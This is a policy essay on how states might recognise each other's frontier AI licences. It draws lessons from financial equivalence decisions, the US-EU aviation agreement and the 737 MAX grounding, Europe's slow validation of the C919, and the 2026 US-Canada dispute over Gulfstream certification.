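# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions between national AI licensing regimes

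## What it means for one state to accept another's AI licence

A frontier AI licence is a state's permission to develop or release one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, on conditions that the state sets and can enforce. If several states require such licences, each must decide what effect another state's licence has on its own territory. Regulators of aircraft, banks, financial markets, personal data and medicines have handled the same problem for decades, in quite different ways. No two states are known to have agreed to accept each other's frontier AI licences, so claims about how they might do so are inferences from these other fields.

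Suppose a developer holds a licence for an AI model in state A, its home state. Before granting the licence, A's regulator tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also inspected how the developer guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. The licence requires the developer to report serious incidents. The developer now wants to sell access to customers in state B, the host state, which has its own licensing law.

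When state A has licensed an AI model, state B can ignore that licence and license the model afresh, with its own tests and fees. It can validate A's licence, which means that B's regulator reads A's file and checks only the points where B's law differs or something looks odd. It can accept the licence as it stands, so that A's permission also applies in B. Or it can accept only A's test results and apply its own law to them. For example, A's laboratory might measure how much the model helps someone who wants to grow a pathogen, and B would decide whether that is too much.

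B could also let foreign developers in without requiring a licence from any state. This involves no judgement about A, though it can look like generous recognition. *The Magnificent Seven*, a 2024 article on cross-border finance by the barrister Foster, gives the British example of the Overseas Persons Exemption, which lets foreign firms do certain business with British clients without British authorisation. Every other route he describes depends to some degree on trust in the home regulator, and typically on a written cooperation arrangement between the two regulators.

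### Recognition, equivalence and harmonisation

Much of the vocabulary comes from finance, where people use it loosely. Foster kept encountering the terms "exemption", "equivalence", "substitution", "recognition" and "deference", and could not be sure that everyone meant the same things by them, so this section defines a few terms.

An equivalence decision is a host state's finding, usually unilateral, that a foreign regime achieves what the host's regime requires. The foreign state need not do anything in return. The EU calls its version for personal data an adequacy decision. Such a finding may allow a firm substituted compliance, which means meeting the host's rule by complying with a comparable rule at home. Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which two or more states accept each other's approvals, test results or inspections.

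Harmonisation means making states' rules the same, whereas states that recognise each other's approvals can keep different rules. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, for example, a product that can lawfully be sold in one country can also be sold in the other. The EU's single market in financial services combines common rules with recognition of the home state's supervision. Harmonisation makes recognition easier to justify but does not bring it about. If A and B enacted the same AI statute word for word, B's regulator could still insist on repeating every test.

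One can compare arrangements by asking what the host state recognises, how strict its test is, who decides, and how the recognition ends.

A state can recognise another state's rules, test results, licences or regulator. The product agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States covers test results, with each country accepting the findings of the other's conformity assessment bodies, which are organisations authorised to test or certify that a product meets legal requirements. Those bodies apply the importing country's rules, and the agreement's general text excludes mutual acceptance of standards. The two countries' insurance agreement goes further and relies on a regulator, since the supervisor of an insurance group's worldwide parent company supervises the whole group.

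Foster doubts that finance could copy the product model, because the home regulator would have to police its firms under the host's entire rulebook. A frontier AI licence would probably resemble product approval in one part and financial supervision in another. A foreign laboratory could run a fixed set of tests before release and compare the results with B's thresholds. Supervision would then continue for as long as customers use the model, which raises the same difficulty Foster sees in finance.

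It matters who decides, because a technical regulator and a government minister have different concerns. Britain splits the decision for foreign clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyer and seller in financial trades. The Treasury decides whether the foreign country's rules are equivalent, and the Bank of England then decides on the individual clearing house. The Treasury's decision can be openly political. Foster accepts that rational grounds for a refusal may include geopolitical considerations, such as whether the two sides can still be expected to deal with each other in good faith.

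A host state can suspend recognition temporarily or withdraw it by a decision. Recognition can also lapse because a time limit runs out or nobody updates the agreement. A unilateral decision is easier to undo than a treaty, because the host changes its own law and answers mainly to its own courts. A treaty adds withdrawal terms and a duty to perform in good faith, which Foster thinks makes recognition more durable. But he found few such treaties in finance and many domestic measures, and he suspects that states like to keep control over ending recognition. A host can also keep extending a time limit. Australia's relief for certain foreign financial firms dated from 2003 and 2004, and the authorities extended it repeatedly. The last extension Foster records ran to March 2024 and came after the bill meant to replace the relief had lapsed.

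### Two ways to test equivalence

Officials can compare two regimes provision by provision (a line-by-line test) or check whether the foreign regime achieves the same result, whatever its rules (an outcomes-based test).

Accepting another state's licence can mean very different things, as an invented example shows. State B's law requires an outside laboratory to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, two employees to act together to unlock the weights, and the developer to report a serious incident within 24 hours. In state A, the developer's own staff run the biological tests, but government scientists attend and may repeat any of them. Instead of a two-person rule, A has a government team try to steal the weights once a year, and the developer loses its licence if the team succeeds. A's reporting deadline is 72 hours.

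A fails all three requirements on a line-by-line test. It may well pass the first two on an outcomes-based test, since the attempted theft is arguably better evidence of security than a rule about who holds the keys. The reporting deadline is harder to satisfy, because a two-day delay changes the outcome if B wants early warning so it can shut off a dangerous service. In that case, B could find A's regime equivalent on condition that developers also report to B within 24 hours.

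An outcomes-based test can be stricter than a line-by-line test. If state A copies state B's statute word for word but employs only four inspectors and has never refused a licence, it passes the line-by-line test but should fail the outcomes-based one.

The European Commission says it takes the outcomes-based approach to equivalence decisions in finance. Its staff wrote in 2017, in a document that Foster cites, that they assess regulatory and supervisory results, "not sameness of texts". Regulators can mix the methods in practice. Foster also describes a 2007 plan by Tafara and Peterson for the American securities regulator, the SEC, to exempt foreign stock exchanges and brokers from registration. The aim was to establish that foreign oversight served the same objectives by comparing laws and regulations in some fourteen areas, including capital, disclosure and investor protection.

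Each method has a weakness that would matter for AI. A list of provisions is easy to check and hard to bend for political reasons, but it rewards states for copying B's rules. B cares about outcomes, but these are hard to observe in AI. Two years of licensing frontier models without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a state regulates well, because catastrophes would be rare under a bad regulator too. B's officials would have to judge A's regulator by proxies, such as how often it refused or delayed a release and what its tests caught. The more the decision depends on such judgements, the more easily other motives can influence it.

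### Reasons for and against

In finance, the main argument for recognition is that it saves a firm from paying to satisfy a second regulator about things the first has already checked. With frontier models, the delay may matter more than the fees. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an American bill that would give the government 30 days to evaluate a model before its release, extendable by another 30. If five states each carried out a review of that length, one after another, they would delay the release by 150 to 300 days.

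If the five worked in parallel, the developer would lose only a month or two, but five agencies would have access to an unreleased model at the same time. Each agency that holds the weights, or the prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, is another place they could leak from, which is a reason to let one regulator examine the model and the rest rely on its report. This would also require fewer skilled testers, and it seems likely that few people can test a frontier model well and that most of them do not work for governments.

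*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports that last point. The working paper covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Four in five of the governing bodies it maps have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

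Against all this stands dependence on a foreign regulator. If A's tests miss a dangerous capability, every state that accepted A's licence has missed it too. Say that one review overlooks a given danger one time in ten. Two fully independent reviews would both overlook it one time in a hundred; under recognition the figure stays at one in ten. (Real reviews are not independent. Regulators read the same papers, use similar tests and get much of their information from the same company, so a second review buys less than this arithmetic suggests. It probably still buys something.)

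*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise for a law that the British government was then preparing. The United Kingdom would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. This limits the damage from a foreign regulator's mistake, provided that someone in the accepting state can notice the emergency.

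The dependence would also be lopsided. Most leading models come from the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues describe the other states as having to govern models from companies they cannot license or tax. Such a state would accept many licences and have few or none of its own to offer in return, so recognition between it and the United States would be mutual only formally. The obvious partners are states that resemble each other. Foster quotes the legal scholar Verdier making a similar point about finance, where mutual recognition seems workable only between states with similar markets, regulatory objectives and capacities.

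The other standard objection is that developers will move to the laxest state. If every member of a recognition scheme must honour every other member's licence, the least demanding licence gives a developer the same access as the most demanding one. Recognition on its own therefore encourages venue shopping. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing this among the purposes of making national rules consistent.

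How serious this is depends on the equivalence test. Developers would gain nothing from a licence that B refuses to accept, so they would settle in the least strict state that still passes. It also depends on whether a licence attaches to a company's legal seat or to its engineers and data centres, because the legal seat is much cheaper to move.

### Frontier AI rules at the end of 2026

A licensing regime in the strict sense makes it unlawful to develop or release an AI system without the state's consent. The binding frontier AI rules in the EU and US states do not require this consent, so they are not licensing regimes in that sense.

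The EU's AI Act sets a separate tier of duties for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, and it already has a clause on accepting foreign testing bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU is the only one of their twenty jurisdictions that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so the other nineteen have no such duty on which to base a licence. Even in the EU, a developer does not need a permit to release its model.

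In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, each with an equivalence clause. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview for developers, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's law, the RAISE Act, looks most like a licensing law because developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million must register with the state. But National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of deployment, which suggests that officials don't have to approve the model first.

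European and American rules share four duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the rules up to June 2026. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks, and reduce those risks. The rules differ more in scope, as the EU covers smaller models than the American states do and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Regulators would therefore find it easier to establish equivalence on what developers must do than on which models and harms the duties cover.

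American federal policy is harder to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points to a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. According to the legal forum Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licence through this order in any case, because the order relied on no statute that would permit one.

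On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for people who are not US citizens. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, and OpenAI did agree to the request. But OpenAI had seen export controls imposed on a competitor, so it had reason to doubt that compliance was optional.

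This clearance would be hard for another state to recognise. The government has not published the framework, so a foreign regulator has no standard to compare with its own. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a host state that wanted to validate an American clearance might be unable to examine the model before release.

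Members of Congress are discussing real licences. The American AI Security Act of November 2026, the bill with the 30-day review, comes close to creating one. A developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a full licence, though she has not introduced her plan as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a public charter like those of national banks, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it still unclear what form AI legislation would take.

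Neither CSIS nor Schwab and colleagues cover China's rules, so their comparisons cannot establish that no state licenses frontier models.

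## Aircraft approvals between the United States and Europe, before and after the 737 MAX

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, a regulator must approve the design and issue a type certificate. In the United States that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each accepts much of the other's work under an agreement that entered into force on 1 May 2011, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. Aviation is a useful comparison for AI licences because a regulator approves a complicated product before release and keeps supervising it afterwards. Recognition has also failed badly in aviation. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the 737 MAX, which both regulators had approved, killed 346 people.

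The two sides spent years checking each other before they signed the agreement. The United States had older agreements with individual European countries, the earliest with Spain in 1957, but EASA was a new agency that the Americans did not yet know. The FAA audited EASA in January 2005 and returned in February 2006, according to the European Commission's (2007) proposal for the agreement. The Americans also asked to follow some European certification projects from the inside, in what the Commission called "shadow certification projects".

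### What each side accepts

The main obligation in the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community* is in Article 4, which requires each side to accept the other regulator's approvals and findings of compliance (decisions that a design meets a particular rule). The article excludes recognition of the other side's standards, except where an annex provides for it. So the EU accepts the FAA's finding that an aircraft meets European rules, but does not have to agree that an aircraft built to American rules is safe enough.

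Foster doubted that finance could copy this arrangement. It is easier in aviation because the rulebooks are similar and a design doesn't change while engineers check it. In simple cases, the home regulator can certify that a product meets both the home rules and the host's requirements on a published list of points where the two differ. If state A and state B had similar AI licensing laws, A's laboratory could test a model against A's thresholds and then run the few extra tests on B's list.

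Article 4 also covers work that regulators hand to industry. The FAA authorises private engineers and companies to make some findings on its behalf, and EASA approves whole design organisations. Each side treats the delegation system the other had when the agreement took effect as equivalent to its own. A finding by a company's authorised staff therefore counts abroad as if the regulator had made it. Delegation systems that either side introduced later need a period of confidence building first.

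Under Article 5, the two sides write annexes on acceptance once they agree that their standards, rules, practices and procedures are "sufficiently compatible". No article defines that phrase. The two sides judge whole regulatory systems, so the test is closer to an outcomes-based one than to a line-by-line one. Regulators compare rules line by line afterwards, when each lists the foreign rules that differ significantly from its own.

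Several articles are meant to keep the judgement up to date. Each regulator may take part in the other's internal quality audits and inspections (Article 7). Each must promptly supply information about accidents and incidents on request (Article 9) and help the other gain unimpeded access to firms (Article 13). The two regulators carry out these checks directly, separately from the international audits of states' aviation oversight. The FAA and the European Commission jointly chair a board that supervises the whole agreement and decides by consensus.

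Under the FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the two regulators also exchange reports of defects, so a manufacturer that reports a failure to its home regulator has met its duty to report to the other one. An AI developer would welcome a similar rule, but a host state that wanted to hear of an incident within 24 hours might not, since the report would have to come through the home regulator.

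### How recognition stops, and what survives

Article 15 preserves each side's power to choose its own level of safety and to take "all appropriate and immediate measures" against a danger. A side can take such measures without the other's permission or advance notice, but it must inform the other as soon as practicable, and no later than 15 days after acting. Either side may also change its rules over the other's objections.

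Ending recognition takes longer. If the regulators disagree about an approval, they consult each other, and either can refer the matter to the joint board. The parties must start formal consultations within 45 days of a request. If those fail, Article 18 allows either side to stop accepting the disputed kind of finding 30 days after giving written notice with reasons. Under Article 19, either side can terminate the agreement, or a single annex, with 60 days' notice.

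Suspending or terminating the agreement does not affect existing approvals. If the EU terminated it, European airlines could keep flying the American aircraft that EASA had validated. Under the agreement, approvals from the older bilateral treaties it replaced also stay valid until they are replaced or cancelled.

Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and few would buy a foreign model if a diplomatic quarrel could ground it. Protecting aircraft already accepted also makes it easier for a government to stop recognition, because its own airlines can keep flying the ones they have. But a host state that loses confidence in the home regulator is left with every product it accepted before then. It can use its emergency power against a particular dangerous product, but only if it knows which products are dangerous.

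An AI agreement with the same clause would leave previously accepted models on sale after the host stopped accepting new licences. The case for this is weaker than in aviation because developers replace models within months. Some customers, however, build products on one model and cannot switch quickly. It is also unclear whether an updated model would still count as the one the host accepted.

### One aircraft through validation

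Aviation regulators face the same question about modified aircraft. They answer it in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, a manual now in its seventh revision that sorts approvals into three routes.

| Route | Typical cases | What the host regulator does | Limit on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair designs, standard equipment | Issues no approval of its own | No fee; may audit a sample each year |
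| Streamlined validation | Simple design changes that need a new certificate; some piston engines and propellers | Issues a certificate without technical review | 4 working hours for a design change, 8 for a type certificate |
| Technical validation | New airliners; major changes with novel or sensitive features | Examines the areas in an agreed work plan | 25% of the actions in a full certification |

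An American company that wants to sell a new airliner in Europe as well applies to the FAA, which passes an application to EASA. A new airliner always takes the third route. For a modification of an existing aircraft, the FAA decides which route applies. EASA must follow that decision even if it disagrees, but can mark it for later review.

The file EASA receives describes the aircraft, the rules that apply, how the company intends to show compliance, any exemptions, and every novel or unusual feature. EASA has 30 working days to ask for anything missing. It then writes a work plan that lists what it will examine itself. The plan can include new technology, a novel use of old technology, a new method of showing compliance, an exemption, or a subject on EASA's published list of safety concerns. If EASA adds a subject that fits none of these criteria, the FAA is supposed to challenge it. The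 FAA checks everything outside the plan against European rules on EASA's behalf.

EASA's engineers next meet the company to understand the design. Its pilots usually fly the aircraft, but they may not use these flights to repeat the FAA's compliance checks. To read a particular test report, EASA needs a manager's approval and a justification, usually that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgement, or that a similar design has had an accident. At the end, the FAA certifies that the airliner complies with the European requirements, and EASA issues its own certificate. European officials don't approve the factory separately, because the annex requires them to rely on the FAA's approval.

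Each regulator can later audit a sample of what it accepted without review, but it may not use the results to question an existing certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

This kind of validation is meant to save work, and it saves a great deal. But it also makes what the host examines depend on what the company and the home regulator describe as new. The same could easily happen with AI licences. A developer might present a model as a routine update of one the host had already accepted, and the host's testers would then look only at the differences the developer and the home regulator had listed.

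### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to both regulators on 28 June 2012 to certify the first 737 MAX as a modification of an earlier 737. When the work finished, an older version of the procedures was in force, but the principle was the same. In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), EASA says it concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to it, including the engines, electrically controlled wing spoilers, and cockpit displays. It also looked at a few other subjects, including unreliable airspeed readings and the rules on electrical wiring. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month.

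The aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions to give the aircraft the stability margins that the rules require. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. According to EASA, nobody had adequately drawn its attention to MCAS as a novel or critical function.

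Article 4 is relevant to how this could happen. Under the American system of delegation, the FAA could authorise employees nominated by a manufacturer such as Boeing to find on its behalf that parts of a design complied, and EASA had agreed to give such findings full weight. EASA's report doesn't identify which findings about MCAS came from Boeing staff and which from FAA engineers, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from delegation. According to the report's summary of the Indonesian accident investigation, investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. The investigators also made findings about the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

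EASA relied on the FAA, which relied partly on Boeing, so a mistake at Boeing could get past both regulators without either examining it closely. The same could happen with an AI licence if the home regulator let developers run their own dangerous-capability tests. The host regulator would then be relying largely on the developer while believing it was relying on a foreign government.

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots knew how to respond to the repeated nose-down commands. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day. This was the usual routine under the agreement, in which the home regulator diagnoses the problem and the host regulator follows.

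A second MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. This time the other regulators did not wait for the home regulator:

- On 11 March the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft.
- On 12 March EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those of foreign airlines.
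- On 13 March Canada closed its airspace to the MAX, and the FAA grounded it in the United States.

The FAA knew the design best, but in EASA's chronology it was the last to ground the aircraft. It may have wanted firmer evidence before acting, or a home regulator may find it harder to ground a product because doing so casts doubt on its own approval. The dates are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a host state cannot count on the home regulator to act first.

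### Europe's separate review

According to Wings Magazine, EASA set four conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory. It also had to complete an independent review that went beyond those changes, and pilots had to receive adequate training.

The third condition was the main departure from the agreement's usual practice. EASA reviewed the entire flight-control system, including the displays, alerts, autopilot and air-data sensors, when it would normally have examined Boeing's repair of MCAS and left the rest of the aircraft to the FAA. Its director, Patrick Ky, described the wider review in a letter to members of the European Parliament, reported by Insurance Journal (2019). Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives*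 (2021) reports that Boeing and some American officials disliked the wider review.

The wider review found problems that a check of MCAS alone would have missed. Damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch without a command from the pilots. When EASA's crews simulated combinations of failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had allowed pilots half a second to recognise certain autopilot problems, and EASA changed the manual to allow one second. It also banned the aircraft from a type of high-precision navigation procedure. Most of the other findings were weaknesses in Boeing's methods rather than immediate dangers, but EASA concluded that the trouble with MCAS's development was "not an isolated case".

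These results are good evidence that a second review is useful, but weaker evidence that EASA would have prevented the crashes by examining the aircraft more closely during the original validation. EASA's team paid attention to how Boeing applied the wiring rules during that validation, and still no one noticed the wiring fault until after the accidents, so a host regulator can miss a problem in an area it has examined, just as the home regulator can.

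The review was also not quite as independent as EASA claimed. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reproduces a January 2021 statement in which Ky said that the agency had done its own flight and simulator tests without leaving the work to anyone else. But according to a footnote in EASA's own report, the pandemic had limited access to Boeing's simulator, so EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests for one failure case. This exception is small, but it shows that even a determined host may depend on the manufacturer's equipment. A state reviewing a foreign AI model would similarly depend on the developer's computers and staff unless it obtained the weights.

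EASA let the MAX return to service on 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding it. Regulators in the United States, Brazil and Canada had already cleared the aircraft (Engineering News, 2021). Before putting the aircraft back into service, European airlines had to install new software, change the wiring, test the sensors, train their pilots and make one flight without passengers.

### The treaty power behind the grounding

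EASA grounded the MAX with an emergency airworthiness directive and a separate safety directive, both instruments of European law. Its report does not cite an article of the agreement with the United States, but the terms and dates leave little doubt about which one applied.

Suspension under Article 18 was not available, because it requires consultations to fail and then 30 days to pass, and EASA acted two days after the second crash. Neither suspension nor termination would have grounded the MAX anyway, because both leave earlier approvals valid and EASA had validated the aircraft in 2017. Only Article 15, on immediate safety measures, fits what Europe did. Europe already had the power under its own law to ground the aircraft, and Article 15 provides that nothing in the agreement takes that power away.

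So Europe grounded the 737 MAX, whose FAA approval it had accepted, while continuing to accept the FAA's other approvals. Caputo and colleagues propose the same combination of reliance and emergency power for AI in Britain. An AI agreement without a clause like Article 15 would be dangerous, because a host limited to the ordinary suspension procedure would have to leave a harmful model on the market.

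The MAX was in one respect an easy case for such a power, because two similar crashes within five months were public and pointed to a common cause. If an AI model helped someone design a weapon without being detected, the host would have much less evidence to act on.

### Trust after the MAX

Before the crashes, the FAA and EASA had been working to check each other's approvals less. They signed a plan in February 2016 to reduce the host regulator's part in validating the other's approvals. In October 2017, a year before the Lion Air crash, Aviation Today (2017) reported on their latest effort to cut duplicate checks, the sixth revision of their procedures. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had become progressively less involved in projects that the FAA approved and would now take a more independent role.

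EASA made Boeing agree to improve its safety assessment methods and planned to check the improvements when it validated the 737-10, a later version of the MAX. But the written rules still favour reliance on the home regulator. The seventh revision of the procedures describes maximum use of the home regulator's system as their "fundamental principle", and the annex still limits the host regulator to a quarter of the work of a full certification. The regulators also record the hours the host spends on each complex project so that they can reduce them.

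The rules allow EASA to examine more when it has a reason, such as new technology or a related accident. EASA therefore probably became more willing to use these exceptions, while the general presumption of trust stayed in place. The best measure of the change would be the number of hours EASA spent on American projects before and after 2019, but public documents do not include it.

In June 2026 the heads of the FAA and EASA reaffirmed their agencies' cooperation at a conference. They pledged to exchange more information about safety oversight, streamline approvals of advanced technologies and meet regularly to review progress (FAA, 2026). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that sharing information strengthens international partnerships. EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, called strong cooperation between regulators "essential" and spoke of preserving public confidence. The announcement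 does not mention the MAX. Both agencies have reasons to sound friendly, since each needs the other to approve its manufacturers' aircraft, and a disagreement over validation can become a trade dispute, as it did between the United States and Canada in 2026 over Gulfstream jets.

### China's C919

European validation of the C919, a Chinese airliner that competes with the Airbus A320neo and the 737 MAX, has been much slower. The C919 has carried passengers in China since 2023, but EASA had not approved it as of July 2026.

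The EU and China signed an aviation safety agreement in May 2019, according to the Hong Kong news report *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* (HK01), so the lack of a treaty cannot explain this. The EU's proposed text covers airworthiness certificates and names EASA and its Chinese counterpart as the responsible agencies. But such a treaty only opens a route to validation. How quickly an aircraft is validated depends on how much of the home regulator's work the host regulator is willing to use.

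Guillermet said in 2025 that certifying the C919 would take three to six years and would not finish that year, though he was confident that the manufacturer, Comac, would succeed. EASA's pilots flew the aircraft from Shanghai in November 2025. Flight testing is the third of four phases. HK01's sources said the faults found in the latest checks were software issues in how the crew interacts with the aircraft and needed only small corrections. By 20 July 2026 the pilots were finishing their flight tests and had found no major hardware risks, according to sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). Those sources could not say when EASA might certify the aircraft. In August the C919 made its first international flight, according to Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026).

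Comparing EASA's handling of the C919 directly with its handling of the MAX would be unfair to the agency. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that European officials had known for decades, whereas the C919 is a new design from a manufacturer with no comparable record in Europe. The FAA and EASA had also audited each other and worked together for years. Still, the MAX went through quickly despite a fatal flaw, so familiarity is a poor substitute for examining an aircraft's new features.

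EASA could also be delaying to protect Airbus, a European company, since every month without a certificate keeps a competitor out of its home market. Nothing in the test pilots' reported findings suggests this, but an outsider would find it hard to tell caution from protectionism. Europe would face the same suspicion if it took years to validate a Chinese AI licence while accepting American ones in weeks.

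A European certificate would also matter outside Europe. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that approval by Western regulators would improve the C919's prospects (Chen, 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*). Malaysia has its own aviation regulator and could accept the Chinese certificate. Nigeria's regulator has considered certifying the aircraft itself. Comac has not applied to the FAA. One Chinese aviation commentator argued in HK01's report that a European certificate would be enough, because it carries as much weight as an American one.

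## The 2026 dispute between the United States and Canada over Gulfstream and Bombardier jets

In January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of using safety approval to protect Bombardier, a Montreal company whose Global business jets compete with those of the American manufacturer Gulfstream. Outsiders can only suspect the same motive in Europe's handling of the C919. Transport Canada, which certifies aircraft in Canada, had not approved four Gulfstream models that the FAA had approved. Trump threatened to withdraw American certificates from Canadian aircraft, and within 25 days Transport Canada had approved all four models.

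### From the threat to the approvals

On 29 January Trump wrote on Truth Social that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800. According to the text of the post in Fox Business' *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft in escalating Gulfstream certification fight*, the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Gulfstream had its certificates. If Canada did not correct this immediately, he would also charge a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

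The two governments were already in a trade dispute. *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (Price and Gillies, 2026) reports that days earlier Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods over a planned deal with China. Gulfstream's oldest Canadian applications had been open for about six years by then, so the trade dispute probably explains the timing of the complaint better than anything Transport Canada did that week.

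On 10 February the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told reporters that he thought "we've resolved the issues with Canada" (Fliegerfaust, *Gulfstream certification*, 2026). Transport Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February. On 20 February the transport minister's office said that the government was still discussing other aircraft with the FAA (Morrison, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*, 2026). Transport Canada certified the G700 and G800 on 23 February.

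Trump later claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream's jets for ten years. The application dates in AIN's *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream’s G700, G800* (2026) do not support this.

| Model | FAA certificate | Application in Canada | Canadian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 |
| G600 | 2019 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 |
| G700 | March 2024 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 |
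| G800 | April 2025 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 |

Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, was also only partly right when she called the certification demands "absolutely recent" in Bloomberg's *Canada Says Jet Approval Trump Complained About Is Underway* (2026). That description fits the G700 and G800 but not the two older models.

### Who may withdraw an American certificate

The FAA withdraws aircraft certificates in the United States, and existing regulations apparently allow it to do so only for safety reasons (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026, *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*). Trump's post gave no safety reason, and the FAA had certified Bombardier's newest jet, the Global 8000, the month before.

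So the post did not ground any aircraft. But Shepardson and Lampert add that federal agencies had eventually carried out similar declarations by Trump, often with exemptions, so Bombardier could not safely assume that the FAA would refuse to carry out this one.

The data company Cirium counted 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service on the American register, from helicopters to airliners. Of these, 150 were Global Express jets, flown by 115 operators. American Airlines and Delta rely on Canadian-made aircraft for many regional flights, so grounding them all would have stranded American passengers before it hurt Canadian manufacturers.

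White House officials soon said that the ban would apply only to new aircraft, according to Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. The narrower threat was more credible because American airlines could have kept their fleets, while Bombardier would have lost new sales in the world's largest market for business jets. European airlines could similarly keep their fleets if the EU ended its agreement with the United States.

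Airline officials warned that if the United States could decertify aircraft for economic reasons, other countries would gain a powerful weapon too. Ordinary trade law gives an accused company a hearing, but Bombardier had no comparable way to contest the 2026 threat, which was made in a social media post. In 2017, by contrast, the Commerce Department put duties on a Bombardier airliner, claiming that Canada subsidised it unfairly, but the US International Trade Commission later ruled that Bombardier had not injured American industry.

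A state could use recognition of AI licences in the same way, but most countries have no frontier developer, so the United States would have no licence to withdraw. It could instead impose tariffs or cut off access to American models, as its export controls on two Anthropic models did in June 2026. A host regulator that asked for more evidence about an American model might therefore put at risk its country's car exports or its hospitals' access to AI.

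### Ice in the fuel

Jet fuel contains a little water. In severe cold the water freezes, and the ice can block a filter or pipe and starve the engine of fuel. This ice forms inside the fuel system, not on the wings, although some reports about Gulfstream mention "de-icing" concerns.

American rules require a manufacturer to show that the fuel system keeps working in these conditions. Gulfstream had not yet shown this in a full-scale test for the G700 and G800, and in October 2023 it asked the FAA for a temporary exemption, which the FAA granted in January 2024. According to JustHelicopters' *FAA extends Gulfstream G700 G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026*, Gulfstream had to finish its certification tests by the end of June 2026 and submit instructions for modifying aircraft already in service by the end of September. It must show full compliance by 31 December 2026, and neither model may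 fly after that date without it.

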